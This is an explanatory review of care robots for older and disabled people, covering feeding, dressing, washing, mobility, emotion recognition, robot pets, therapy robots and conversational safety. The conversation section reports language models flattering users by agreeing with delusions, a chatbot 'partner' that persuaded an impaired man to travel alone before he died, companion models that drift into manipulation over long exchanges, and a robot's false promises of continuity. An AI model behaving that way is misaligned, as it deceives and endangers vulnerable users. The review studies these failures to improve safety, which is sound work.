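Thirteen of the 15 participants ranked WAFFLE first overall, though the set-up probably helped it a little. The robot stood to one side, so people using the mouth trigger had to turn towards its camera for every bite, and the fixed interval of 45 seconds is a long wait for someone eating alone. In conversation, the fixed interval did just as well as WAFFLE on timing, and one participant felt that WAFFLE was "smothering me with food" when they hoped to talk.

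The test also showed that the robot stopped by mistake when people opened their mouths for the spoon, because the sensors registered this as a signal to halt. In the next study, the robot therefore delivered the spoon without stopping once it was within five centimetres of the mouth. This prevents the false stops, but within that distance the timing software can no longer halt the spoon if the person coughs or turns their head. Only the robot's other safeguards, such as its force limits, still apply.

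The next study tested WAFFLE in the homes of a man with a spinal cord injury and a woman with multiple sclerosis. Each ate six pieces of fruit alone and six in company. He chose the robot's least assertive setting and she chose the most assertive. Both found the timing right when eating alone, but she found it slightly early in company. The robot paused when she sneezed. She preferred it to her carers, who sometimes offer food while she is talking or watch television instead of watching her. The study covered only 24 bites and did not compare WAFFLE with any other way of triggering a bite, so it shows only that WAFFLE can work for two people who think clearly and can explain what they want.

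Judging when to offer food would be much harder with someone who has dementia. WAFFLE moves when chewing and talking stop and the head is still. A person with dementia may hold food in her cheek without swallowing it, or doze off during the meal, and either could look like readiness. A head tremor could cause the opposite error and keep the robot waiting indefinitely. People who cannot manage a manual trigger have the most to gain from automatic timing, but they are also most at risk from a wrong prediction, and nobody like them took part in the training or the tests. Until someone tests it with them, a carer should confirm each mouthful.

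### Six meals at home

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes the arm used in the home test, which can swap its fork for a cloth to wipe the mouth or a mug with a straw. The researchers first asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want from such a robot, and collected 46 types of request. Some of these conflict. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached the face, while another, who has a breathing tube in the throat, has to eat slowly.

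Users can change FEAST's behaviour by asking in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into new settings, and a separate check rejects any value outside a permitted range. The language model may add only three kinds of step to a routine: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from positions the researchers have tested.

This limits the damage a misunderstanding can do, but a permitted setting can still be wrong for the person. High speed is permitted for picking up food, for example, but hurrying the meal could harm the user with the breathing tube. A designer could let a clinician lock such settings for each user. A milder mistake happened in the home trial when the woman asked to end each sip by pressing a button, and the language model applied the change to the fork and the cloth as well. She needed several exchanges with the software to work out what it had done and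 correct it.

The robot also has to locate the mouth correctly when the food arrives. By default, FEAST measures the position of the head once, then stops a set distance in front of the mouth so that the user can lean forward. If she turns to answer someone after the measurement, the fork still goes to where her mouth was. One interviewee had worried about this. For users who cannot lean forward, the arm follows the head continuously, places the food inside the mouth and yields when it meets resistance. The software ignores faces outside the expected area, so it should not bring food to a carer standing behind the wheelchair.

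Stopping the robot is not always safe once the fork is in the person's mouth, because they cannot easily pull away from a rigid arm. FEAST's fork holder has a weak point designed to snap under too much force, so that the fork tip comes loose from the robot. Both the user and a researcher had an emergency stop button.

In January 2025, two people ate three meals each with FEAST in their own homes. Over the five meals with solid food, the robot picked up a piece on 106 of 122 attempts and delivered a piece on 70 of 76. Researchers stepped in 18 times. Fifteen of those interventions were for problems with the hardware or the tablet interface, often a damaged marker on the mug or a network fault, and two were for problems with the robot's feeding skills.

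The number of interventions is a poor measure of how serious each fault was. When the woman leaned forward to drink, her head dipped, and the software mistook this for the nod that meant she had finished, so the robot pulled the straw away too soon. This was a nuisance for her, and she solved it by switching to a button, but someone with poor trunk control might be left leaning forward with no straw to drink from. At other times the robot failed to deliver a bite, did not detect this, and went back to the plate with the food still on its fork. The users worked out that they could tell it to spear an empty part of the plate and then try again.

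Both users felt they had more control over their meals than with a human carer. They knew the robot unusually well because they had worked with the team since 2022 and are co-authors of the paper. Researchers set the table height and the limits for head position before each new scene. The users' diagnoses match those of the participants in the WAFFLE home test, who had also used FEAST before, so the home results for both systems probably come from the same two people.

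In homes, feeding robots can also cause harm in ways that have little to do with the fork. ICT&Health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently* covers another feeding robot used outside the laboratory and notes that a robot that is too heavy can tip over a table. If there is hot soup on the table, it can scald someone who cannot push back her own wheelchair.

### Eating in company

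Timing is harder at a meal with friends, because the person's attention is on the conversation. The woman who used FEAST had set it to continue automatically after 100 seconds at her social meal, and she kept watching the countdown while trying to follow what her companion was saying. She also had the arm withdraw after every bite when she ate in company, because it was otherwise between her and the person she was talking to.

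In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to imagine a restaurant meal with a feeding robot, while software drew the scenes they described. No robot fed anyone, so the study shows what they wanted without testing it. They wanted many ways to give the robot commands and very little noise from it. Some asked for a light or sound before the arm moves, and one suggested a red, yellow and green signal. Such a signal would also give everyone else at the table time to move a hand or a glass.

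One participant wanted a carer to be able to correct the robot, because a carer who knows the person may understand what she meant better than the robot does. A carer may also recognise choking sooner than the robot. The same participant imagined a robot that cuts meat with a knife and fork and reaches for shared dishes, which would put a blade and hot food among several moving people. The distance rules in E2-CARE, described earlier, would have to cover the other diners too.

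Participants in Kashyap and colleagues' study wanted the robot to learn about their needs but not their disabilities. This is usually possible, since a robot can store "pieces no larger than one centimetre" or "thickened drinks only" without storing the diagnosis behind it. But if the user then asks for a steak, the robot will treat her request as a change of taste unless someone has marked the limit as medical.

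### Dressing

Once a sleeve covers the hand, the camera can't show whether a thumb has caught in the lining or the elbow has bent inside the fabric. The robot has to estimate where the arm is from its last visible position and the pull on the gripper. A snagged cuff and a trapped thumb both increase that pull, but pulling harder would free the cuff and injure the thumb. The robot should therefore ease off and ask, or try again from a slightly different angle.

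A limit on force protects the skin better than the joints. Suppose a caught sleeve pulls sideways on the resident's hand with 20 newtons, a fifth of the level at which the benchmark described earlier puts the start of pain in the forearm muscles. Her hand is about 0.6 metres from her shoulder when her arm is straight, so the torque on the shoulder is

20 × 0.6 = 12 newton-metres

Holding an arm out horizontally takes about 9 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder, if the arm weighs three kilograms and its weight is centred 0.3 metres from the joint. A pull that feels mild on the hand can load the shoulder more than the arm's own weight does. After a stroke, weak muscles may no longer hold the joint in place, and the same pull can partly dislocate it. Designers should therefore limit the torque at each joint as well as the force on the skin.

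Carers usually put the weaker arm into a garment first, so that the stronger arm does the awkward bending afterwards. A robot therefore needs to know which arm is weaker, which it cannot work out from the shape of the shirt. It also needs to know how far the person can move that day, because a stiff shoulder may reach higher after a warm bath than at six in the morning. Simulations of how cloth sticks and slides, such as *Wearing A Coat*, can help predict how the fabric will pull, but not how much movement the wearer's shoulder will tolerate.

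A person being dressed may not report pain. Someone with advanced dementia may stiffen, grimace or push the robot away instead of saying her shoulder hurts, and the robot could mistake the stiffness for tight fabric. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing while a fold of cloth beneath her presses into her skin, and a sore may appear only hours later, so the robot has to check that the cloth lies flat.

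### Washing

Washing involves contact over much of the body for minutes at a time. Pressing too hard can tear fragile skin or rub a sore, while pressing too lightly leaves sweat and dirt in the folds of the skin, where infection can start. The robot's log may still record a completed wash when dirt remains. Someone with nerve damage may also not notice that the water is too hot.

*High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* recorded three clinicians washing six able-bodied people aged 22 to 31 with a wet wipe. The 128 recordings cover the arms, legs, back and some other areas, but not the hands, chest or pelvis. A soft robotic hand on a robot arm then repeated the strokes on a mannequin. When the arm simply replayed the movements, it often lost contact or pressed too hard, because the mannequin's real shape differed from the computer's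 model of it.

An improved version wore the same pressure-sensing glove as the clinicians. It moved towards the body until the total pressure matched the recording and backed away when the total went higher. This corrects the most obvious fault, but the total can be correct even when the force is dangerously concentrated in one spot. Ten newtons spread over 50 square centimetres of palm produce a pressure of 2 kilopascals, but the same force under one square centimetre of fingertip produces 100 kilopascals, which could injure thin skin. The controller would treat the two as equal. A safer controller would also limit the pressure at each sensor.

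The pressures it copies were measured on young, healthy skin, so they are a poor target for an 84-year-old. The people in the recordings also sat upright on a stool, but many people who need washing are in bed. When the clinicians gave full assistance, they lifted and held a limb while they washed it. A robot with one arm cannot do both, and if it relies on the person to hold up her own leg, it has to detect when she tires. A mannequin never flinches or slides down the pillow, so success on one is weak evidence that a robot can cope when a person does.

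### Walking, fetching and transfers

The resident's own robot doesn't feed or wash her, but it shares a hallway with her. Suppose it weighs 25 kilograms and bumps into her at 0.4 metres per second. The energy of its movement is

½ × 25 × 0.4² = 2 joules

If the bump makes a 60-kilogram woman fall and her centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules, roughly 200 times the energy of the bump. A robot can therefore pass a test of how hard it hits people and still cause a fall that breaks her hip.

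She can also fall without any collision. People recover from a stumble by taking a quick step, which requires clear floor. Even if the robot stays 30 centimetres from her body, its base may be where her foot has to land. Halving the robot's speed more than halves its stopping distance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of one metre per second squared, it needs 20 centimetres to stop from 0.4 metres per second, but only 8 centimetres from 0.2.

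A robot that starts up beside a person after standing silent for an hour may startle her into turning or stepping back. The warning sounds that diners asked for could make this worse in a quiet hallway, and she would not see a warning light behind her. The robot should start slowly, where she can see it, and with a soft sound she already knows.

If a person loses her balance, she may grab the robot. A 25-kilogram robot with its weight centred over a base that extends 17 centimetres to each side starts to tip when she pulls sideways on its mast, at a height of one metre, with about 42 newtons. This is roughly the weight of four kilograms, far less than she would put on a handrail. The robot may also roll away. A machine that people will grab needs either a base built to support them or a shape that they are unlikely to lean on.

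A robot can also make errors when it fetches things. If it stops too far away with a woman's tea, she has to lean out past her feet to reach it. If it lets go as soon as she touches the cup, the tea lands in her lap, and if it holds on too long, she will tug at it. A full cup of 400 grams weighs about 4 newtons, so the robot could keep its grip until it is carrying less than 1 newton, when she is holding most of the weight. Putting the cup on the table beside her armchair avoids the handover, provided she is already sitting down. She might also trip over something the robot dropped on the way and didn't detect.

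Nursing home workers wanted support with walking most in the survey that The Korea Daily reported. To provide it, a robot must predict when a resident's knees will give way and be strong enough to hold her. A person of 60 kilograms weighs about 590 newtons, and a transfer, such as moving her from the bed to a chair, can put most of that weight on the helper. Pulling her up by the arms can injure her shoulders, and dragging her across a sheet can tear her skin.

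A lifting robot also cannot rely on stopping to keep someone safe. If it freezes halfway, the person is left hanging from its arms or sling, and if it lets go, they fall. It has to be able to lower them gently, even after a power failure, so it must locate the nearest safe seat before lifting. It also needs the person's cooperation, because someone who forgets what is happening and tries to stand up or climb out halfway through will shift their weight in a way the robot did not plan for.

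### A robot with an arm in one household

Robbie, the Stretch 4 robot in Brian and Brenda Marquis's home, is still far from doing these tasks. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the trial with funding from the US National Institute on Aging. According to O'Brien, the robot follows a programmed care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. It uses its own cameras and sensors, and others installed in the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. It can hold out a water bottle with a straw and help read the small print on a medicine bottle. O'Brien does not say whether anyone controls it remotely during its daily rounds, but at a university demonstration an engineer operated a robot that brought a colleague a drink.

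The robot mostly prompts Brian, and a prompt can cause physical harm without the robot touching him. For example, he could fall if he is dizzy when he stands up to exercise. Brenda, who now goes out without him, says that "Robbie's gonna take care of him". The robot can remind him about lunch, but its arm cannot clear his airway if he chokes or lift him off the floor. So before a carer goes out, the household needs to know what will detect such an emergency and who will come.

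O'Brien's report mentions no faults, but it profiles one family and is not a safety record. The article *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, lists questions a family should settle beforehand: who checks the battery, who updates the schedule, and who notices when a sensor is wrong or the connection fails. It adds that private individuals cannot yet buy Stretch 4 for help at home. Hello Robot offers home use only through small trials with engineers and occupational therapists, so a family in a trial has expert help that an ordinary buyer might lack.

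### Counting injuries and near misses

These trials provide little evidence of how often care robots hurt people. Jenamani and colleagues sorted their interventions by the part of the system that failed, which helps engineers repair it but doesn't show how close the user came to harm. Padmanabha and colleagues mainly measured timing, workload and preference. Even if none of FEAST's 76 attempts to deliver food hurt anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as 4% per attempt, because at that rate there would be about a 4.5% chance of no injuries in 76 attempts (0.96⁷⁶ ≈ 0.045).

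A rate far below that would still be too high for daily use. If one delivery in 1,000 caused an injury, someone who takes 45 mouthfuls a day would be injured about every three weeks. To be 95% sure that the rate is lower than one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 deliveries in a row without an injury, or 200 meals of 15 mouthfuls. Databases of medical device incidents cannot establish the rate on their own, because they list reports without counting how often people used the device safely. They may also miss research robots that are not sold as medical devices.

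Near misses are more common than injuries, so recording them can reveal a problem sooner. A useful record would include times when a person turned their head and the robot's fork ended up beside it, when the robot moved a straw away mid-sip, and when a resident held the robot's mast to steady herself. For each one, the carer or researcher would note what the robot had predicted, what the person did and what prevented an injury. If a researcher standing beside the table prevented it, the same error could hurt someone who eats alone.

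## Errors in emotional care: comfort, coaching and conversation

Mistakes in emotional care are rarely as easy to spot as physical ones. When a robot's fork stops beside someone's cheek, an observer can record a near miss. But if a resident tells a robot something painful, gets a cheerful answer and never raises the subject again, the log shows a pleasant conversation, and her daughter has no reason to look into it.

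### How a robot estimates feelings

A robot can estimate how someone feels from their face, voice and words. In *CASIE*, Vasiliu proposed a healthcare robot that would combine all three with the person's posture and a running record of their mood. Software finds the face in the camera image, crops the image and scores each of a few labels, typically anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. It also measures features of the voice such as pitch, loudness and pace. A language model can estimate feeling from the words.

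Face-reading software is less accurate on older people, who make up most of a care robot's users. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models*, tested five freely available programs on 2,052 photographs of 171 adults posing six expressions. All five were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. The two most accurate programs were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs. They correctly labelled over 90% of the younger group's neutral faces but only about 31% of the older group's, and they labelled 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry. Human raters were also less accurate on older neutral faces, but by only 11 points.

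This error matters because a robot sees a face at rest for most of the day. Suppose the resident's face is neutral in 90 of 100 glances and sad or angry in the other 10. A program that misreads 62% of neutral faces would wrongly report distress about 56 times. Even if it also caught all 10 real cases, only about 15% of its reports would be right.

The other three programs were trained on a different collection and mostly missed fear, disgust and anger on older faces. Their confidence scores also became less reliable with age, which would be a problem for any robot that uses them to decide whether to act or ask. Part of the problem looks easy to fix. When Wang retrained only the last stage of each program on photographs of 36 older people, the gap between older and younger faces nearly closed. However, the new training and test pictures came from the same studio collection, so the result may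 not hold in a dim living room.

Even a perfect program of this kind would recognise expressions, not feelings. The people in Wang's photographs were acting on instructions, so the right answer for each picture is the expression the photographer asked for. Nobody recorded what the person felt. Subtler emotions may have no right answer. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts each rated for 40 emotions. The experts agreed little on most of those emotions.

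Illness and disability further weaken the link between expression and feeling. Parkinson's disease stiffens the muscles of the face and flattens the voice, so someone who is enjoying herself may look blank and sound bored. Dementia can dull expression, and some people with brain disease laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad. Autistic people may show distress or pleasure in ways that strangers misread, such as smiling when anxious. As with unusual movements, a change from the person's usual behaviour is better evidence than a general label. Even such a change doesn't establish how the person feels, but it is a reason to ask.

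### "I don't want to be a burden"

Suppose a resident tells a robot, with a small laugh, that she doesn't want to be a burden. The robot's software estimates the probability that she is distressed at 0.1 from her face, 0.2 from her voice and 0.7 from her words. If it averages the three, it gets 0.33. That is below its threshold of 0.5, so the robot treats her as content and offers her a cheerful game of guessing old songs.

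Averaging the signals let her face and voice outweigh her words, which were stronger evidence. Many people laugh when they say something difficult, so her smile is a poor guide to how serious she is. A designer should let certain words trigger a response by themselves, whatever the face and voice suggest.

She may mean that she doesn't want her daughter to drive over again this week, or that she is embarrassed about needing help with washing. She may also believe that her family would be better off without her, which clinicians treat as a warning sign of suicide. The robot cannot tell which from one sentence, and the game prevents it from finding out, although asking "What makes you feel like a burden?" would take a few seconds.

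The mistake can also reinforce itself. She plays out of politeness and smiles at a song she remembers. Software that learns from her reactions will record that the game worked and offer it sooner next time, while she learns there is no point in telling the robot such things.

### What trials of robot animals show

A robot animal cannot make this mistake, because it doesn't answer in words. It also suits places where a live pet is impractical. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* notes that most Australian care homes do not let residents keep pets, and that visiting animals raise concerns about infection and animal welfare. Whether robot animals help residents is less clear.

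*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants, from children to people with dementia. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and apathy, improved significantly. The effect size, g, was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). This is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate.

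That result came from six trials, and removing any one of five of them made it non-significant. The effect in a new setting was predicted to fall between −0.42 and 1.30, so a care home that buys a robot cannot count on any benefit. Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of this finding as low and that of the other six findings as very low. They concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

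*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an earlier, more favourable analysis. Across 14 studies with 1,256 people, agitation fell by 0.38 and positive mood rose by 0.43, with no significant change in depression, anxiety or quality of life. Kim and Jeon's estimate for agitation, 0.32, is almost the same, but they had only four trials for it and used a method that gives wider margins of error when trials are few. The two analyses therefore differ more in the certainty of their estimates than in the size of the effect. A small calming effect is plausible, and larger trials could confirm it.

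The number of published papers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Four of the papers that Kim and Jeon found on PARO, the robotic seal, drew on the same group of 415 Australians with dementia, and three others shared a Norwegian group.

Findings also differ on who benefits. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a PARO study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that PARO seemed to help people with advanced dementia more. Until trials resolve this, staff will learn more about whether PARO helps someone from a few supervised sessions than from the person's diagnosis.

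In most care homes, whether residents use the seal depends on staff time. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested it in sessions that health professionals did not lead. Six group homes with 85 participants offered it either once or three times a week for a month. In the homes with three weekly sessions, the caregiver burden score fell significantly, by 3.29 points, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not significant. Easing the burden on carers is worthwhile, but it is not evidence that the seal comforts residents. Because every home had the robot, the trial cannot show that PARO works better than a soft toy or no intervention.

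### Robots that guide therapy exercises

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts, test them against the facts and change the habits that go with them. Therapists set exercises to do at home, but many patients skip them. In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot could help. For 15 days, 38 university students did the exercises with a small crocheted robot called Blossom, with a text chatbot or on ordinary worksheets. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote the replies for both the robot and the chatbot, and students in all three groups typed their answers. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional for the last seven.

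| Measure | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finished | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Distress score on day 1 | 67.4 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| Fall in distress by day 15 | 8.8 | 1.7 (not significant) | 17.8 |
| Compulsory days when anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Optional days used, on average | 2.1 of 7 | 3.7 of 7 | 1.1 of 7 |

The worksheets, the cheapest option, came with the largest fall in distress over the two weeks. The robot did best within single sessions, but part of the drop in anxiety may have been recovery from nervousness about the robot itself. Students in the robot group were more anxious than the chatbot group before their first session, and several said that the unfamiliar machine made them nervous. After adjusting for anxiety before each session, Kian and colleagues found that robot and chatbot users finished with similar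 anxiety, about six to seven points below the worksheet group. The chatbot group also began with less distress, so it had less room to improve. Optional use did not differ significantly between the groups.

Robot users were nevertheless more forgiving of the language model's faults than students who used the same model as a chatbot, who often complained that nobody was there. One student took the robot's advice to talk to people who cared about them, and went to a best friend with a problem they had been putting off. But some users of both versions felt worse after a session because it had made them dwell on their troubles. Others found the advice generic, and one said that the robot always suggested calming down.

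Kian and colleagues excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression, and the website showed a helpline number after each session. A second copy of GPT-3.5 checked every reply for problems before the student saw it, although a checker built on the same model may miss the same problems. Two clinicians read about a tenth of the conversations and judged that the model followed the aims of the exercises, often leaving the set structure to respond to what the student needed. Despite the checks, the software still sometimes made false statements such as "Let's talk about this next time". It kept nothing between sessions, but some students believed that it remembered them.

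A later study using GPT-4o, *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026), moved much of Blossom's work to a website and remote servers so that a robot costing about $400 could offer a full course of exercises. In the laboratory, 103 students with at least mild anxiety each did one conversational exercise and two physical ones, such as paced breathing. Stress fell by 1.40 standard deviations and anxiety by 1.25. These are large changes, but the study had no comparison group, and an hour and a half in a quiet room, with time to settle in, might have produced some of them without the robot.

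Four women in their twenties then used the system at home for six weeks. They found it easy to use, but all four had technical failures, including interrupted speech and lost data. Some had to retype their answers, which is tiresome after a breathing exercise and could be much worse after writing down a painful thought for the first time.

The DART study also excluded people at risk of suicide, so neither it nor the earlier trial shows how such a robot responds to a crisis. All the participants were students or other young adults who could read a screen and type. An 84-year-old with memory loss may not be able to remember a thought long enough to test it against the facts.

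### How conversation goes wrong

A request that is harmless from a younger person can be dangerous from an older one. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of someone who asks how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark, and of a question about the highest tower nearby, which sounds like tourism until the person adds that she is old and life feels meaningless. The paper lists 50 risks that fall more heavily on older users, drawn from incident reports, a thousand posts on an elder-care forum and earlier interviews. In one of the incidents, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after a chatbot "partner" persuaded him to travel alone.

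Fan and colleagues then gave ten language models the same 500 risky requests. A safe reply had to mention the particular risk to an older person and avoid helping with the dangerous act. Separately, they asked each model only whether the request was risky. Finally, they added a separate program that identified the risk and gave the model written guidance before it replied. The table shows five of the ten models.

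| Model | Recognised the risk when asked | Safe replies | Safe replies with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6% | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.8% | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 45.0% | 88.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59.0% | 28.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.4% | 22.6% | 72.0% |

When asked to assess risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every request as risky, but it answered fewer than half of them safely. For such a model, the simplest remedy is to have software prompt it to assess the risk before every reply. Having a model check its replies afterwards works less well. GPT-5.1, for example, flagged only 22% of its own replies, although 44% were unsafe.

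These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scoring was also strict. Most of GPT-5.1's failures were partial, and a reply counted as a partial failure if it suggested a safer method but didn't mention the user's age-related risk. A robot that met this standard in every conversation would soon annoy someone like Anthony Niemiec, who still trims his own trees at 88. Guidance improved the scores partly because it told the models to do what the judges were looking for.

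Health advice can be correct in general but wrong for a particular person. Suppose the resident asks what to do about her evening tablet. For many medicines, the usual advice is to take a missed dose as soon as you remember it. But she may have taken the tablet an hour ago and forgotten, and with an anticoagulant a second dose could cause bleeding. A language model cannot determine this from her question alone. The robot should check the dispenser's record and give an answer that her pharmacist has approved, or put her through to someone who can decide.

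The danger with delusions is that the robot will agree with them. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. If the resident says that the neighbour comes in at night and steals her purse, the robot may sympathise and suggest changing the locks, which strengthens her belief. Flatly contradicting her may frighten or anger her and end the conversation. The robot can take her distress seriously without confirming the story, for instance by saying that losing a purse is upsetting and offering to help look for it. It should also tell her daughter, because people do steal from older people and the accusation may be true.

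All of Fan and colleagues' tests used single requests. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. One language model played a user with a detailed background and another played the companion, in 1,300 situations designed to provoke harms such as manipulation, verbal abuse or encouragement of self-harm. Across ten companion models, 9.8% of conversations became unsafe when the companion replied once, 19.7% with three replies, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. Of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, 84% had a safe first reply, so a test of single replies would have missed them.

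Long conversations are riskier mainly because they contain more replies, any of which can fail, and not because each reply is more dangerous than the last. In the seven-reply conversations, about 4.6% went wrong at the first reply, a further 5.6% or so at each of the second and third, and only about 2.2% at each of the last two. The simulated users were trying to cause failures and were not specifically old, so these rates do not apply directly to the resident. Still, a robot that talks to her every day will produce thousands of replies a year.

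With seven replies, the unsafe share varied widely by model, from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. Models that rarely produced hate speech or sexual content could still treat the user badly within the relationship. Liao and colleagues trained a detector on the failures, and it identified the type of harm better than existing filters did. But it scored only 0.24 out of 1 on disregard for the user, the category that best fits the offer of a song game to a woman who has just called herself a burden. That exchange is hard for a filter to catch because no single sentence in it is offensive.

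### Responding to a crisis

A robot in someone's home needs a crisis procedure from its first day, even if its maker sells it only for reminders and company. Researchers can exclude people at risk of suicide from a trial, but a household cannot exclude a resident, who may be well when the robot arrives and in despair a year later.

General safety filters are a poor basis for detecting risky remarks. OpenAI's moderation filter caught 5.7% of the risky requests in GrandGuard. When Fan and colleagues retrained a different filter on examples of these risks, it caught 96%, but it also wrongly flagged about 4% of safe requests. At that rate, if one in 1,000 of a resident's remarks at home were risky, the filter would raise about 39 false alarms for each real one.

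As with a possible fall, the robot should usually ask first. It stops generating its own replies and uses sentences written by a clinician. It asks what she meant and, if her answer leaves any doubt, whether she is thinking of ending her life. Clinicians ask this directly, because the question does not put the idea into someone's head. If she says yes, or won't answer after a worrying remark, the robot tells her it is calling someone, connects her to a crisis line or a person she has chosen, and stays with her until someone answers. If she says she has already taken an overdose, it calls the emergency services at once.

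A helpline number on a screen may be enough for a student who talks about self-harm, but someone with dementia may forget the number, or why she needed it, before she reaches the phone. If she makes such a remark, a robot that fetches things must also not bring her a knife, or any medicine beyond the dose that is due, until a person has spoken to her.

Some remarks are sad without being dangerous, and she should be able to make them in private. She and her family can agree beforehand which statements the robot will pass on, as they did for refused tablets. The robot should not promise to keep secret anything it will report.

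### The dispute over deception

Some critics object to emotional care by robots even when it goes well. The best-known case is *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Linda Sparrow and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. They argue that a robot cannot care about anyone, so an older person who takes comfort in its affection is mistaken about something important in her life. People want to be cared about, not merely to believe they are. In their view, a life that only seems full of affection is worse for the person living it, even if she never finds out, and whoever gives her the robot to create that impression wrongs her.

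One reply is that the belief is false but the benefit can outweigh that. If a woman who cries out every evening grows calm with a seal in her lap, refusing her the seal on principle leaves her worse off, and the alternative may be medication. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* mentions a nursing-home study in which people with severe dementia used fewer psychotropic drugs while taking part in group sessions with PARO. But this defence depends on evidence of benefit, which is weak for robot animals, and it fails where a person is available to sit with her instead.

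Another reply is that the comfort doesn't depend on a false belief. People cry at films without thinking that the characters exist. The students who used Blossom knew it was a machine, and one of them still said it was "like a friend or a pet". If the resident strokes a robot cat and jokes about its batteries, nobody has deceived her. But while a student can drop the pretence at any moment, someone whose dementia is getting worse may start by pretending the cat is alive and come to believe it within a few months. Others may not notice the change, because she still strokes the cat in the same way.

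Dementia carers offer a different defence. They often don't correct a false belief, because doing so can cause distress. If a resident asks when her husband will be home, telling her that he died three years ago can make her grieve as if she were hearing it for the first time, and she may ask again the next evening. Many carers respond to the feeling instead and invite her to talk about him. Fan and colleagues wrote a safeguard that likewise instructs the model not to confront confused users with reality or quiz their memory. Researchers have also compared robot pets to doll therapy, in which people with dementia hold and look after a doll.

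The comparison with a human carer is imperfect because a carer who plays along about the husband may be misleading the woman about him, but is really concerned for her. With a companion robot, she may be wrong to believe that it is concerned for her. Dignity is another worry. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* notes concerns that social robots treat patients like children or make dementia care less human.

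The objection applies to some designs much more than others. PARO makes seal noises but no spoken claims. Hyodol's maker deliberately had the doll say it had waited all day for its owner. Blossom's remarks about next time were accidental. None of the three replies to the objection justifies them, because they gave people a false belief that no one had intended or shown to be helpful. Designers can remove such lines and have the robot say it is a machine whenever someone sincerely asks.

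Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could test whether the comfort depends on believing the robot is alive by giving two groups the same robot, reminding one group every day that it is a machine, and comparing how calm the groups are. They could also ask people with dementia, on good days and bad, whether they think the robot seal is alive, and record how distressed they become when someone corrects them. But no trial can show whether a comforting false belief harms a person who never discovers it, because her mood and symptoms would be the same either way.

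## Keeping people engaged for months without making them dependent

A robot can move safely and speak tactfully but still fail a resident who has stopped listening to it. If it has interrupted her television programmes all week to offer her tea, she may dismiss its warning that the oven is on. In keeping with reablement, the robot leaves her to turn the oven off herself, so safety requires her engagement, meaning her willingness to keep using the robot and respond to it.

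Too much engagement can harm a user. She may enjoy the robot so much that she stops phoning her sister, or trust it so much that she no longer checks the oven herself.

### Social credibility and the disengagement threshold

Menon and Holthaus, in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, explain engagement partly through social credibility, or how well a robot keeps to social norms. Interruptions matter a lot for a robot that mainly gives reminders. Users in earlier research found reminders irritating when the robot repeated them often, used a mechanical voice or gave them at a bad moment. Credibility also depends on how close the robot comes, whether it responds to feedback, and whether it has made clear what it can and cannot do.

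Designers can build in some norms from the start, such as never following an adult into the bathroom. Other norms change with time. For example, a robot may follow a small child into a bedroom but should stop doing so as the child grows up. A robot loses credibility when it behaves inappropriately and can regain it when it behaves well again.

People can trust or like a machine that has little social credibility. They trust a smoke alarm without thinking of it as sociable, and they grow fond of robot pets, which have fewer social norms to follow. Holthaus (2021), in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, also separates credibility from acceptability. A robot that interrupts a conversation may be credible, since people do that too, but not acceptable, while one that pretends to share someone's feelings may be acceptable but not credible. Holthaus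 adds that it is not yet clear how to measure credibility, which limits how designers can use the idea.

The disengagement threshold is the level of credibility below which a person is likely to stop responding to the robot, even to future safety warnings. They may switch it off or ignore it. Menon and Holthaus compare this with drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning, even though they agreed it would help them. Menon and Holthaus also describe pilots who tried to debug an automatic system when it did something unexpected. A resident who has only ever heard the robot offer tea might likewise respond to an oven warning by pressing buttons to make the robot behave normally.

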